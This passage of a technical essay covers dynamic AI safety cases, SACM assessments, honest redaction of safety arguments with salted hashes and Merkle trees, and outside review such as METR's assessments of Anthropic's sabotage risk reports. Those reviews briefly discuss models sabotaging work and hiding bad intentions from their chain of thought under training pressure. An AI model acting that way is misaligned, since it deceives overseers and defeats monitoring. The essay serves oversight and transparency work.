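If M's developer reviews the case only after a customer causes harm, it will learn about C4 too late. As a remedy, Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed a partly automated management system in a 2024 paper on dynamic safety cases for frontier AI. The system helps a developer write the case and revise it over time. They demonstrate it on a safety case template for cyberattack capabilities.

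The proposal combines two ideas from self-driving vehicles. Cârlan's checkable safety arguments connect parts of an argument to the engineering documents they depend on, so software can find the parts that no longer match after a change. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, recommends safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim still holds in use. For C3, the obvious indicator is the time engineers take to close each bypass, with an alarm at 72 hours.

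C2 is harder to monitor. Suppose the developer tests S every week on 200 requests picked at random from a much larger pool like R, and an alarm sounds if S lets through five or more, since that would put the week's result below 98%. If the true rate is 99%, chance alone will set off the alarm in about 5% of weeks, or two or three times a year. If the rate drops to 97%, there is a 28% chance each week that the alarm won't sound. Testing more requests would reduce both errors, but people would have to grade more responses. A developer that gets used to false alarms may also respond slowly to a real one.

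C4 needs a different kind of indicator, because a weekly test on requests like those in R can't show that R is the wrong set. The developer could review accounts that other evidence has linked to attacks and count how many of their requests S allowed. That might have exposed the three scripts after the first attempt, but only after someone had misused M. Cârlan and colleagues stress that getting the original argument right remains most important, especially where the possible harm is severe.

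A dynamic safety case still needs a frozen version for comparison. If the developer adjusts a claim slightly each time an indicator is triggered, comparing the current case with the September baseline will show how much it has weakened.

### Assessments in the draft of version 2.4

The assessments in OMG's draft for SACM 2.4 let people record conflicting judgements of a case, and could also record changes to it without editing the original. An assessment is a SACM model with an identifier that marks it as an assessment. An element in the assessment, called the replacer, can take the place of an element in the original case, called the replacee. The replacee keeps its text and status.

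Each replacer can have a change type of unchanged, addition, deletion or modification. An addition has no replacee. For a deletion, the replacer must be a Null, an empty element that removes the original from the assessor's version. A Gap can list the elements that would fill it.

A replacer can also have a consistency status. It is "consistent" if it does what the case needs, "recheck" if it seems right for now, "needsRevision" if someone still has to change it, "changed" once they have, and "obsolete" if the case no longer needs it. According to a note in the draft, both lists come from Cârlan's *Checkable Safety Arguments* (2024).

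M's developer might record its response to the three scripts as follows. R2 is the new test set, S2 is the new version of the safeguards, and L8 is the link from E5 to C2.

| In the assessment | Replaces | Change type | Consistency status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap: no test covers an attack that a user splits into harmless requests | nothing | addition | none |
| C8: R2 represents what novices would ask | C4 | modification | recheck |
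| C9: S2 stops at least 98% of the attacks in R2 | C2 | modification | needsRevision |
| Null | L8 | deletion | consistent |

C9 needs revision because the developer hasn't yet decided what counts as stopping a half-finished attack. The Null removes the old report's support, since E5 is about R and can't establish anything about R2.

An assessment can also include earlier assessments, in order. A later judgement overrides an earlier one on the same element, and the new assessment's own judgements override both. The auditor could include the developer's assessment and disagree with C8 while keeping the developer's view on record. OMG also suggests using the mechanism to record how a case develops before publication, including lines of thought the author abandoned. M's developer deleted C5 and C6 after the new test. Under the draft, it could instead have replaced each with a Null and kept the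 originals.

The draft doesn't quite fit a frozen case, though. By convention, it uses ordinary references for elements in the same model and web-style addresses for elements in another. It defines both kinds for citations but only an ordinary reference for the replacee. Read strictly, this means the assessment and the original belong to the same model, which the developer would have to reopen to add the assessment. The developer could avoid this by copying the frozen case exactly into a new model and assessing the copy. The developer also shouldn't rely on the assessment's identifier to tell assessments apart, since the draft doesn't require the identifier to be unique.

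It isn't clear whether the September beta includes the mechanism. On 21 September, OMG's issue list still showed the proposal for assessments as open, but it showed the other 58 proposals as open too, so the list is weak evidence of what the task force adopted. A draft introduction from OMG mentions assessment as part of the standard, and the draft conformance chapter has an entry for it, which suggests that OMG meant to include it.

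Developers can't count on other people's tools to support assessments. OMG's *Advanced SACM Capabilities with Examples*, the draft chapter that contains them, is labelled "informative", so it isn't a binding part of the standard. The OMG conformance text makes support for assessments a separate option, so a tool could conform to the main part of SACM 2.4 and ignore them. For now, developers could do the same job with a new frozen case and a written list of differences, though this would take more typing.

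### Does a frozen case go out of date too quickly?

A critic could object that freezing the case preserves a description of a system that no longer exists. Developers can change a system prompt in minutes, and they may adjust safeguards every week. By November, M may differ from the September release in thirty small ways. Anyone who reads the September case as a description of the current M will be wrong, and the signature may make them more confident in the error.

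The objection holds for that kind of reader. The frozen case is evidence about a decision, and it stays accurate about that decision. It is a poor guide to the current system unless someone checks that the system is still the same. The manifest makes most of this check easy, because the developer can hash today's prompt, settings and weights and compare them with September's in under an hour. A living case with no manifest can be just as out of date, and there is no quick way to find out.

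The harder part of the objection is the amount of work. If the developer had to repeat the whole process for each of thirty changes, it would probably start to skip steps or put off useful repairs to S. A sensible compromise is to state in the original case which later changes are acceptable. For example, M's case could argue that lowering the filter's limit below 0.70 is always acceptable for C1, because S would still refuse everything it refused before, and more. The developer could make that change the same afternoon and add a line to the register. Raising the limit would need a new test, and new weights or a wider group of users would need a new frozen case.

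The developer could run a short test before each change in between, such as a reworded system prompt, and a full comparison with September every month. The monthly comparison would catch small losses that add up. For example, ten prompt changes that each let through two more requests in R would lower the developer's own count from 993 to 973, making C2 false.

Comparing files cannot detect changes outside the system. Novices learn new tricks from each other, and the tools they use alongside M improve. Every hash could match in November even though C4, already a guess in September, had become a worse guess. The developer should therefore also give the frozen case a review date, when someone should recheck the assumptions even if nothing in the manifest has changed.

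## Redacting an argument package

Suppose the head of safety first considered M on 20 August and turned it down because the outside tester's count in E3 was too low for C2. The developer froze that case too. After the novice's attack, a regulator and a group of M's customers both ask to see the frozen case.

The developer has good reasons to hold back some of the package. An attacker could use the 72 hours in C3 to work out how long a new trick is likely to keep working. E3 quotes the 31 answers that the tester thought would help with a cyberattack. Whatever the legal grounds for withholding these, the developer has to produce a redacted case, which is a copy of the frozen case that leaves out some content for a named audience. It is hard to do this without making the argument look better or worse than it is.

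### The package interface

SACM has a built-in way to show part of a case, the package interface, which is a package made only of citations. The owner of an argument package creates one citation for each element it wants to disclose and leaves out the rest. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Packages* compares an interface to a public header file, which lists the functions that other programs may use without showing how they work.

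OMG illustrates this with a car. The engine and the driver controls each have their own safety case, and each case shows two claims through an interface. A binding, the package that joins other packages, uses these four claims to support a claim about safe engine control in the whole car's safety case. The car maker can use the engine maker's claims without reading the argument behind them.

A package may have several interfaces for different audiences. M's developer could make an interface for the regulator that cites every claim and link, and another for customers that leaves out C3.

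The developer has to assume that its audiences talk to each other. Suppose one copy of C2 reads "S blocks at least 98% of the harmful requests in [withheld]" and another reads "S blocks at least [withheld] of the harmful requests in R". Anyone with both copies can read the whole claim. The developer should therefore keep a list of everything it has shown and check each new interface against the whole list.

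A binding can also expose more than the owner intended. A binding that names an interface gives access only to the elements that the interface cites, but one that names the package itself gives access to everything in the package. Martin (2019), in *text and figure mismatch ArgumentPackage&lt;--&gt;ArgumentPackageInterface*, reported that the standard's text and diagram disagreed about whether an argument binding should name an interface or a package, and OMG changed the text to packages. But the formal rule below that text still requires interfaces in version 2.3. A tool that enforces the formal rule would stop an author from binding to the security team's whole package, while a tool built from the text would allow it.

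### Selecting what to show and removing what is secret

Here is part of M's argument package with the customers' interface, in simplified form:

```
<argumentPackage id="P1">
  <claim id="C1">M, released through an API with S, gives novices no material help...</claim>
  <claim id="C3">The developer fixes new bypasses within 72 hours</claim>
  <argumentPackageInterface id="I1" implements="P1">
    <claim id="X1" isCitation="true" citedElement="C1" assertionDeclaration="asCited"/>
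  </argumentPackageInterface>
</argumentPackage>
```

I1 cites only C1, but anyone who opens the file in a text editor can read C3 on the third line. OMG's text for version 2.3, like version 2.2, places an interface inside the package it refers to, so a developer who sends the package sends everything in it, including C3.

If the developer cut I1 out and sent it alone, customers would receive X1, which only points to a sentence they don't have. The developer would have to copy the sentence into X1, and the formal rules don't require the copy to match the original. I1 must also refer to exactly one package that it describes, in this case P1, which customers can't open. XMI files can refer to elements in other files, so I1 might still pass a format check, but some tools would probably report a missing element or fail to open the file.

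It is safer to use the interface as a list of elements to copy. A program reads I1 and copies only the cited elements, with their text, into a new file. The interface then records what the developer chose to show, and everything else is redacted by being left out of the new file.

Version 2.4 would make it easier to keep the two separate. Since citations in OMG's draft annex can point to other models, I1 could cite C1 from a separate file. Customers would still need either the text of C1 or permission to fetch it. The web-style identifier in a citation might also reveal confidential information, for example if it ended in "fix-within-72-hours".

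The same annex lets authors set a visibility on any element, and OMG's draft diagram shows two values, public and private. Marking an element as private probably doesn't redact it. OMG means this part of SACM to replicate the foundations of UML or a related language, and in UML tools an element's visibility controls where other elements may refer to it, as Microsoft's *IPackage Interface* explains. If the developer marked C3 as private, the words "72 hours" would still be in the file.

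Elements are public by default in OMG's draft, so if a developer's redaction program leaves out only those marked private, it will send any that nobody remembered to label. A program that copies only elements someone has approved may leave out some that the customer should receive, but the customer can ask for more.

### Citations without their originals

Suppose the regulator's interface contains X4, a citation of C4 marked asCited. If the regulator's copy doesn't include the original C4, the regulator's software can't look up C4's status or detect that the developer only assumed it. The label might even mislead a careful reader, because OMG also describes an asCited claim as one "supported by the cited claim", while C4 itself has no support.

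The developer can avoid this by writing the status from the frozen case into the citation:

```
<claim id="X4" isCitation="true" citedElement="C4" assertionDeclaration="assumed">R represents what novices would ask</claim>
```

This appears to be valid in versions 2.2 and 2.3, because the rule for interfaces requires a citation and a cited element, but not the asCited label. The regulator can still see from the isCitation flag that X4 stands for another claim.

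The draft annex for version 2.4 drops asCited from the declarations, so a citation would presumably have its own declaration, and OMG's draft diagram makes "asserted" the default. An unlabelled citation of C4 would then look like a claim the developer was ready to defend. Under 2.3, the regulator can at least see that the status is missing.

### Where an interface can go

Under OMG's text for version 2.2, an argument package that contains other argument packages may contain only argument packages. An interface is a kind of argument package, so if the developer puts I1 inside P1, as the standard requires, P1 breaks this rule because it also contains claims. OMG's own car example breaks the rule too, since the engine's argument package holds two claims alongside an interface.

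OMG's text for version 2.3 keeps both statements. The nesting rule is written in ordinary prose without a formal constraint, so many tools won't enforce it, but one that did would reject a file that followed the example. The developer can probably satisfy both statements by putting I1 in an outer package and all the claims in a package nested inside it. I1 would then describe the outer package. This works only if a claim in the inner package also counts as within the outer one, which the standard doesn't settle.

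Version 2.4 seems to remove the clash. In the draft annex, an argument package can own claims, other argument packages and interface packages at the same time.

Interfaces to the other two kinds of package also have gaps. Under the written constraint in OMG's text for 2.3, an interface to an artifact package may contain only Artifacts. It could show the regulator the records of test report A1 and candidate 2, but strictly not the relationship that connects the test to candidate 2. The regulator would have to guess that the report and the model belong together.

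The text of SACM 2.3 lets an interface to a whole assurance case contain complete terminology packages, but the formal rule below it allows only interfaces to those packages. A developer who followed the text could send every definition in the case, including those for claims it had withheld.

### Four ways to withhold C3

The developer has to redact the 72 hours in C3 from the customers' copy. It also wants to withhold E2, the response drill log that supports C3, because the log describes two real bypasses.

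| Method | What customers see | Does the file stay valid? | Does the argument mean the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete C3 | L1 leads from C2 alone to C1 | Yes, once the developer has removed every link to C3 | No, C2 now seems to be enough |
| Mask the text | C3 reads "[withheld]" | Yes | The structure does, but customers can't judge L1 |
| Use a vaguer claim | "The developer fixes new bypasses within a week" | Yes | No, the premise is weaker |
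| Withhold only the file for E2 | C3 in full, and a reference to a log they can't open | Yes | Yes, but customers can't check it |

Deletion is the most misleading option because the remaining file looks complete. If the developer deletes C3, it must also delete L3, the link from E2, because C3 is L3's only target. L1 needs at least one source and still has C2, so a format check would find nothing wrong. But the developer never asserted that blocking 98% of requests is enough by itself. The check would fail if the developer deleted both C2 and C3, because L1 would then have no source.

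Masking works because SACM requires an element to have a name but makes its description optional. Strictly, "[withheld]" isn't a claim because it can't be true or false. The developer could instead write "The statement called C3 in the frozen case is true", which is a claim but doesn't reveal what C3 says. Customers would know that C1 depends on something they haven't seen.

It is better for a vaguer claim to understate the original than to overstate it. "Within a week" follows from "within 72 hours", so if C3 is true, the vaguer claim is true too. Some customers may decide that a week is too long and reject L1, although they would have accepted it with the real figure. That is fair, since the developer bears the consequences of its own secrecy. "Quickly" would be a worse choice, because a hopeful reader might take it to mean within an hour.

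Withholding only the file changes the argument least, but it doesn't hide the 72 hours. This suits the regulator, who is allowed to see C3 but perhaps has no secure place to keep a description of working bypasses. For customers, the developer should either mask C3 or replace it with the claim about a week, and withhold the log in both cases.

SACM has no label for redacted elements, but the developer can attach a TaggedValue to each altered element to record the redaction method and who is allowed to see the original. This is better than using the isAbstract flag. That flag marks an element as part of a template, so readers would think that the developer had never filled in C3.

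### Calling a withheld claim an assumption

Suppose the developer shows C3 to the regulator but removes E2 and L3, leaving nothing beneath C3. An editor might mark C3 as assumed to keep the package tidy.

That would be false, because the developer does have support for C3, though only from two bypasses. The regulator would conclude that nobody had tested the engineers' response.

The more serious problem is that relabelling can hide the weakest premise, C4, even though its text stays in the package. In the frozen case, C4 is the only assumption, so anyone who reads the declarations will find it quickly. If the developer withholds the evidence for C2 and C3 and marks both as assumed, the regulator sees three assumptions and cannot tell from the labels that the developer has evidence for C2 and C3 but only guessed at C4, which later proved wrong.

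Marking C3 as "needs support" would also be wrong, since the support exists and the developer has only hidden it. The developer should leave C3 as asserted and add a tag such as "support withheld: one document", because otherwise C3 would look the same as an asserted claim that never had any evidence.

### Evidence against a claim

Report E1 supports C2 and report E3 counts against it. Leaving out E1, E3 or both would have very different effects, though a developer might think any of these choices even-handed.

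| The regulator sees | What C2 looks like |
|---|---|
| E1 and E3 | Disputed: 988 or 957, when it needs 980 |
| Only E3 | False |
| Only E1 | True, with eight requests to spare |
| Neither | Unsupported |

Leaving out E1 makes the developer look worse than it should, and the regulator will ask whether there is any evidence on the other side. The regulator has no reason to ask about a missing E3, because C2 looks settled without it. The developer also has a motive to repeat the mistake with E3 but not the one with E1.

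E3 still contains 31 dangerous answers. The developer can withhold only the file and keep the reference to E3, the counter link L4, and a statement that an outside tester counted 957, since the regulator needs that count much more than it needs the answers.

The same care applies to anything else that weakens the case. K1, the claim about how far to trust E1, is attached to L2 through an optional field, so if the developer deletes it, the file stays valid and E1 looks more reliable. Without C4 and L5, the inference L1 looks unconditional.

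Software can also do this damage by accident. A cleaning program might strip every attribute that it doesn't recognise. If it removed isCounter from L4, E3 would become evidence for C2:

```
<assertedEvidence id="L4" source="E3" target="C2" isCounter="true"/>
<assertedEvidence id="L4" source="E3" target="C2"/>
```

Similarly, C4 would change from assumed to asserted if it lost its declaration. Before sending a redacted case, the developer should run a program that lists every counter link, defeated element, assumption and claim about confidence in the frozen case and checks that each has left a visible trace in the redacted copy. A person then has to read the text of each trace.

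### Where secrets survive

A developer can mask the right claims and still leave their contents elsewhere in the file. The table shows what might remain after the developer masks the English text of C3.

| Place | What it might give away |
|---|---|
| Name | "72-hour fix", if the editor masked only the description |
| Note | "Engineers say 48 is possible, but promise 72" |
| TaggedValue | The name of the company that supplies one of the filters |
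| Translation | The German text of C3, in full |
| Terminology entry | A definition of "new bypass" that gives an example |
| ArgumentReasoning | AR1, which says that engineers soon close any gap |
| Identifier | "C3-filter-supplier", or a jump from C2 to C4 if someone deleted C3 |
| File location | A folder with a customer's name |
| Reference to a template | The template's wording: "fixes new bypasses within N hours" |
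| Shape of the tree | How many elements lie under C3, and whether any count against it |

Terminology entries can hold the text of an argument as well as definitions. Under a constraint in OMG's SACM 2.3 specification, if a piece of text points to an Expression in the terminology package, its own content should be empty. The developer wrote C1 as an Expression, so its words are only in the terminology package. C1's text field is already blank, so masking it would not hide those words.

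The shape of the tree is harder to redact. Suppose the argument for C2 has one claim for each filter in S, and the developer masks all of these claims. An attacker who counts seven masked claims knows that there are seven filters to get past. If one of the claims has a counter link, the attacker also knows that someone found a problem with one of the filters. The developer could collapse the seven claims into a single masked claim, but then the regulator couldn't tell whether the withheld argument was long or short. The developer can reasonably keep the shape in the regulator's copy and remove it from the public copy, provided that the collapsed claim still has a tag showing that there is an objection beneath it.

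Version 2.4 would give a redactor more places to search. In 2.3, a note belongs to the element it describes, so deleting C3 deletes its notes. The draft annex turns comments and named values into separate objects that can each refer to one or more elements. If someone deletes C3, a comment about it could stay in the file, no longer attached to anything. The draft's new fields for locating evidence could also reveal a server's name or the title of a secret chapter.

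The developer should therefore redact a case by copying approved fields one at a time into an empty file, rather than by deleting things from a full copy. It should then search the result for known secret terms, such as "72", the supplier's name and the German for "bypass". The search won't find a paraphrase like the one in AR1, so someone who knows the secrets also has to read the result, preferably while trying to infer them from it.

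### Proving that the copy matches the frozen case

The regulator may reasonably wonder whether the rest of the copy is genuine. It can't check the copy against the hash in August's signed manifest, because that hash covers the full case file and can't be recomputed without the redacted text.

One way to let a regulator verify a redacted package is to hash each element separately before the release decision and list the hashes in the signed manifest. The regulator can then check each element it receives without seeing the withheld ones. The redacted copy has to use the exact text from the frozen file, because any change to an element would change its hash.

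Hashes of short sentences are easy to attack, though. If customers know that C3 says "The developer fixes new bypasses within N hours", they can hash that sentence for every N from 1 to 1,000 and look for a match. An ordinary laptop would find the correct value, 72, in well under a second.

To prevent this, the developer adds a salt, a long random number, to each element before hashing it. The developer gives the regulator the salts for the elements it discloses and keeps the others secret. With a 128-bit salt, each guess at the sentence would have to be tried with about 3 × 10^38 possible salts, which is far too many. Every element needs its own salt, because if C2 and C3 shared one, anybody allowed to check C2 could use its salt to test guesses at C3.

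A Merkle tree combines all these hashes into one. The program hashes them in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, is left. The developer signs the root.

Here is a tree for four elements of the August case, with three-digit numbers in place of real hashes. To keep the arithmetic simple, each parent is the last three digits of 31 × left + 17 × right.

```
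                436   root, signed in August
              /     \
          451         615
         /   \       /   \
      412    687   155    930
      C2     C3    L2     L4
```

For example, 31 × 412 + 17 × 687 = 24,451, so the number above C2 and C3 is 451. This rule would be useless in practice, because anyone could find other text that gives the same numbers. A real tree would use a function such as SHA-256 at every step.

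Suppose the developer withholds C3 from customers. It sends them C2, L2 and L4 with their salts, and only the number 687 for C3. A customer hashes the three elements and gets 412, 155 and 930. Combining 412 with 687 gives 451, combining 155 with 930 gives 615, and combining those two gives 436, which matches the signed root. If the developer had changed "98%" to "99%" in the customers' copy of C2, its hash might have been 208 instead of 412. The root would then have been 392, and the customer would have known something was wrong.

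Most developers could use a plain list of hashes, which is easier to explain than a tree and takes up just 32 kilobytes for a case with 1,000 elements. With a tree, a reader who receives one claim from that case needs only about ten other hashes to check it. A tree would make more sense for larger collections, such as when the developer also wants to be able to disclose single responses from millions of test results.

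These checks give different results for the four methods of redaction. They catch the misleading deletion because L1 in the frozen case names both C2 and C3, and a version that names only C2 won't match its hash. Masking passes if the developer supplies the hash of the original. Withholding the file for E2 also passes, since it changes no element of the argument.

A vaguer claim fails because the frozen case contains no sentence about fixing bypasses within a week, so the regulator would have to trust the developer that the claim follows from C3. The developer can solve this by writing the public wording before it freezes the case and including that wording in what the head of safety signs. The same applies to interfaces and to rewritten citations such as X4. The developer then also chooses its public wording before it knows whether the model will cause trouble.

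Redactable signatures are another option. An ordinary digital signature fails if anyone removes a word from the document. A redactable signature lets someone remove parts of a signed document and produce a valid signature for the rest, without the signer's secret key. Some schemes also let the signer choose which parts must stay. The head of safety could use such a scheme to make C4, L4 and K1 permanent, so that a communications team could later remove a supplier's name but not the objections.

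Some redactable signatures hide that anything was removed. That might be useful for a medical record, where a visible gap could itself reveal a diagnosis. It would be a bad choice for a safety case, because a reader who doesn't know about a gap can't ask about it.

### What the proof leaves open

A matching root shows that the disclosed elements were in the signed case, but not that they are true. If the developer's staff miscounted the responses in E1 before the case was signed, the root would still match.

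It also doesn't show that the withheld elements are harmless, so a developer could hide E3 and the cryptography would still be valid. In the example, the developer could withhold both L2 and L4 by sending the single number 615, and the root would still be 436. Customers would know that part of the tree was missing, but not that it contained two links or that one of them counted against C2.

The developer can reduce this problem by splitting each element into two leaves. One holds the label, which gives the element's type, its declaration, what it connects to and whether it is a counter link. The other holds the text. The developer always discloses the labels, so customers can see that a counter link against C2 exists even if they can't read the tester's report. The manifest should also state the total number of elements, which makes it harder to leave some out unnoticed. The labels reveal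 the shape of the tree, so this method suits disclosure to a regulator better than disclosure to the general public.

The tree also can't prove that the developer prepared only one case. On 20 August the developer could have prepared two versions, one with E3 and one without, and signed and timestamped both. A redacted copy of either would pass every check. To rule this out, the developer could send its manifests to an outside body that keeps a numbered register and accepts only one manifest for each decision. The developer would then have to choose a version that day, before it knew who would ask to see it.

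## What outside parties receive and what they can conclude

The developer can't sensibly send the same file to every outside party that contacts it. The regulator asks for both of M's frozen cases, the rejected one from August and the approved one from September. Customers want to know whether to go back to M once the developer restores access. An auditor, an independent evaluator and a newspaper also write in.

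### Who needs which parts

The auditor in this example checks whether the developer followed its own rules, while the evaluator tests M and judges whether the claims are true.

| Reader | What the reader has to decide | What the developer may want to withhold | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whether the developer broke the law or must change M | The tester's 31 dangerous answers, if the regulator can't store them safely | The means to check the tester's grading |
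| Auditor | Whether the developer followed its release procedure | Training methods and model weights | Little, if the auditor can check hashes at the developer's office |
| Independent evaluator | Whether the claims are true | How each filter in S works | Time, because the evaluator has to rediscover weaknesses that the engineers already know |
| Customer | Whether to use M, and with what extra protection | The 72 hours in C3 and the response-drill log | Any idea of how long a bypass might stay open |
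| Public | Whether the developer and the regulator are doing their jobs | Anything that would help an attacker or a competitor | The chance to notice what every insider missed |

The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold the test set R and the dangerous answers, but a developer can also use it to hide a failure. If S worked badly in Welsh, knowing this would help an attacker, but a customer in Cardiff would very much want to know it too. The developer could at least disclose that S is weaker in some languages without naming them.

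Security is a separate concern that involves the developer's own systems, such as where the filters run and who can access the weights. An outsider who sees none of this has to trust that novices can reach M only through the API.

Trade secrets mainly protect the developer. They still deserve some weight, because a company that had to give its training methods to competitors would probably write less in its safety cases. But readers sometimes need to know those methods to judge a claim about a model's behaviour.

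Privacy is usually the easiest concern to handle. The drill log names engineers, and the developer can replace the names with job titles. But if one person did two jobs, such as writing the case and approving it, the titles would hide that, and readers should know it.

*Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly sorts the results of biology evaluations into what members should publish, what they should share only within networks of trusted experts, and what they should keep private. Information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it more widely won't create a hazard, so anyone who wants more disclosure has to make the case for it.

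*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes sending safety-critical information to governments and to other developers, with independent experts advising both. Sharing with competitors is awkward for a company with trade secrets, but competitors may need some facts more urgently than anyone else. If the novice's three scripts worked on M, they might already work on other companies' models.

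### What Anthropic withheld and what METR found

Anthropic's risk reports are the best-documented example of redaction by an AI developer. They contain claims and evidence, as well as some passages that the public can't read, but they are not SACM files.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models will act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and concluded that this risk was very low but not fully negligible. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, read the unredacted report and published its own assessment.

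METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers four questions about the redactions in Anthropic's report: how extensive they were, whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them were right, whether the balance with transparency was reasonable, and whether any hidden passage mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were small and concerned how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains models, how its models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. METR confirmed that Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that the rest of the text was intact.

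METR accepted Anthropic's two reasons for the redactions, misuse and commercial sensitivity, but asked for a public summary of the redacted explanation of how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Anthropic then disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power, and added some detail on how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the estimates and the remaining details, though these were the only redactions material to its assessment. Public readers therefore know that the estimate exists and that it mattered, but not what it was, and METR couldn't directly verify it.

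METR made its most useful discovery by asking questions, and redaction had little to do with it. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Such pressure matters because a model that loses points for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Someone who read the full text without asking questions would have missed the error, because Anthropic itself hadn't known about it.

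METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February 11 and March 3 versions of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic had revised the report in between. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists five redactions, each with a footnote. Anthropic had labelled four as intellectual property, but METR found that one of these was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic had attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside. These corrections are minor, but readers with only the public version could not have made them.

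Much of the evidence in that review came from private correspondence. METR asked more than two dozen questions and dropped or downgraded several objections because of the answers. For example, Anthropic had scanned its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks it trains models on, for incentives to seek power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of them and people had done a basic check of those. METR passed this on to readers, but it did not assess whether each private answer belonged in Anthropic's report.

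METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines a section that had no marked redactions but relied heavily on unpublished material, especially a survey of 16 staff about whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR called this summary inaccurate after learning that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question, even after a follow-up. The other 15 had put the chance below 50%, the lowest answer on the form, so the summary would have been the same if all 15 had thought the chance was 40%.

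A document with no redactions can therefore withhold more than one with five. M's developer could publish a summary with the sentence "S blocked 98.8% of harmful requests in our tests" and leave out the outside tester's figure of 95.7%. Rules about marking redactions would not apply, because nothing would have been redacted.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the evidence in the section inadequate to establish this. METR relied on its own tests and on months of people using Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. M's customers also have evidence from use, and theirs includes the attack.

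### How independent the reviewer is

According to METR's *Featured Research* page, METR takes no payment for risk assessments, though AI companies have given it free access to models. Anthropic could check both of METR's 2026 reviews of its reports for confidential information and veto their publication, but it used neither power to change METR's conclusions. The only change METR reports making was to reword one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6. METR wants future agreements to cover redactions only.

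METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out of a different arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the companies had the right to approve the public report, but each could redact or anonymise its own non-public information. METR noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. Each company could also leave silently before approving any of its information for release, so readers can't tell from the report whether a fifth company joined, disliked what METR found and left.

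METR admits that its need for good working relationships affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. In some cases it also left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It stands by its conclusions and wants clearer disclosure standards next time. Readers need to know the terms of a review, but few companies or reviewers are this open about them.

### When Anthropic has to arrange a review

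Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, included terms for redaction and outside review. The wording here comes from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8. The company may redact a risk report for reasons including legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the final unredacted report, so many people inside the company could object to a misleading public version.

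Outside review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has probably helped double the pace of AI progress. A report is significantly redacted if someone who read only the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agreed with its conclusions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the capability test as a very high bar.

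A model like M would fall into this gap, because its skill at cyberattacks would not make it highly capable in this sense, however much it helped criminals. Anthropic could therefore publish a heavily redacted report on such a model without a compulsory review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to oversee Anthropic, partly fills the gap, because Anthropic gave it the power to request a review and to approve the choice of reviewer. Anthropic has also arranged reviews that this rule would not have required, including METR's reviews of the reports on Opus 4.6.

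In a compulsory review, the reviewer sees everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships there. They must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic handled the review. Anthropic also wants to avoid reviewers whose success depends entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. That may be the hardest condition to meet, since anyone who wants to test unreleased models needs a company's permission.

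Nuclear regulation in the UK has a stronger version of this arrangement. When a company submits a new reactor design for the Generic Design Assessment, it publishes a version of its safety report without commercially sensitive or security information, and members of the public can comment. The Office for Nuclear Regulation works from the fuller documents. Readers of the public version can rely to some extent on this regulator, which has its own engineers and legal powers and doesn't depend on the company's goodwill for further documents. METR can publish a disagreement, but it can't stop a release. Reactor designs also change much more slowly than AI models, so the regulator has years to review them.

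### What the law allows developers to withhold

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets frontier developers redact the documents they publish under the law when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They can redact information for privacy only when a privacy law requires it. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing what it redacted, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

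New York has adopted the same terms in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as worded in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the amended law keeps the redaction and retention terms. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

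An earlier version of the act was stricter. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes a yearly independent audit, with a redacted report for the public and unredacted material kept for the government. The amendment bill replaced that version with a new article, whose transparency section only requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk.

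Developers who sign the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI give the EU's AI Office their full safety report on a model, except for anything that national security law forbids them to share. They publish summaries when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. Under the code's transparency chapter, signatories are also expected to keep old versions of a model's technical documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market.

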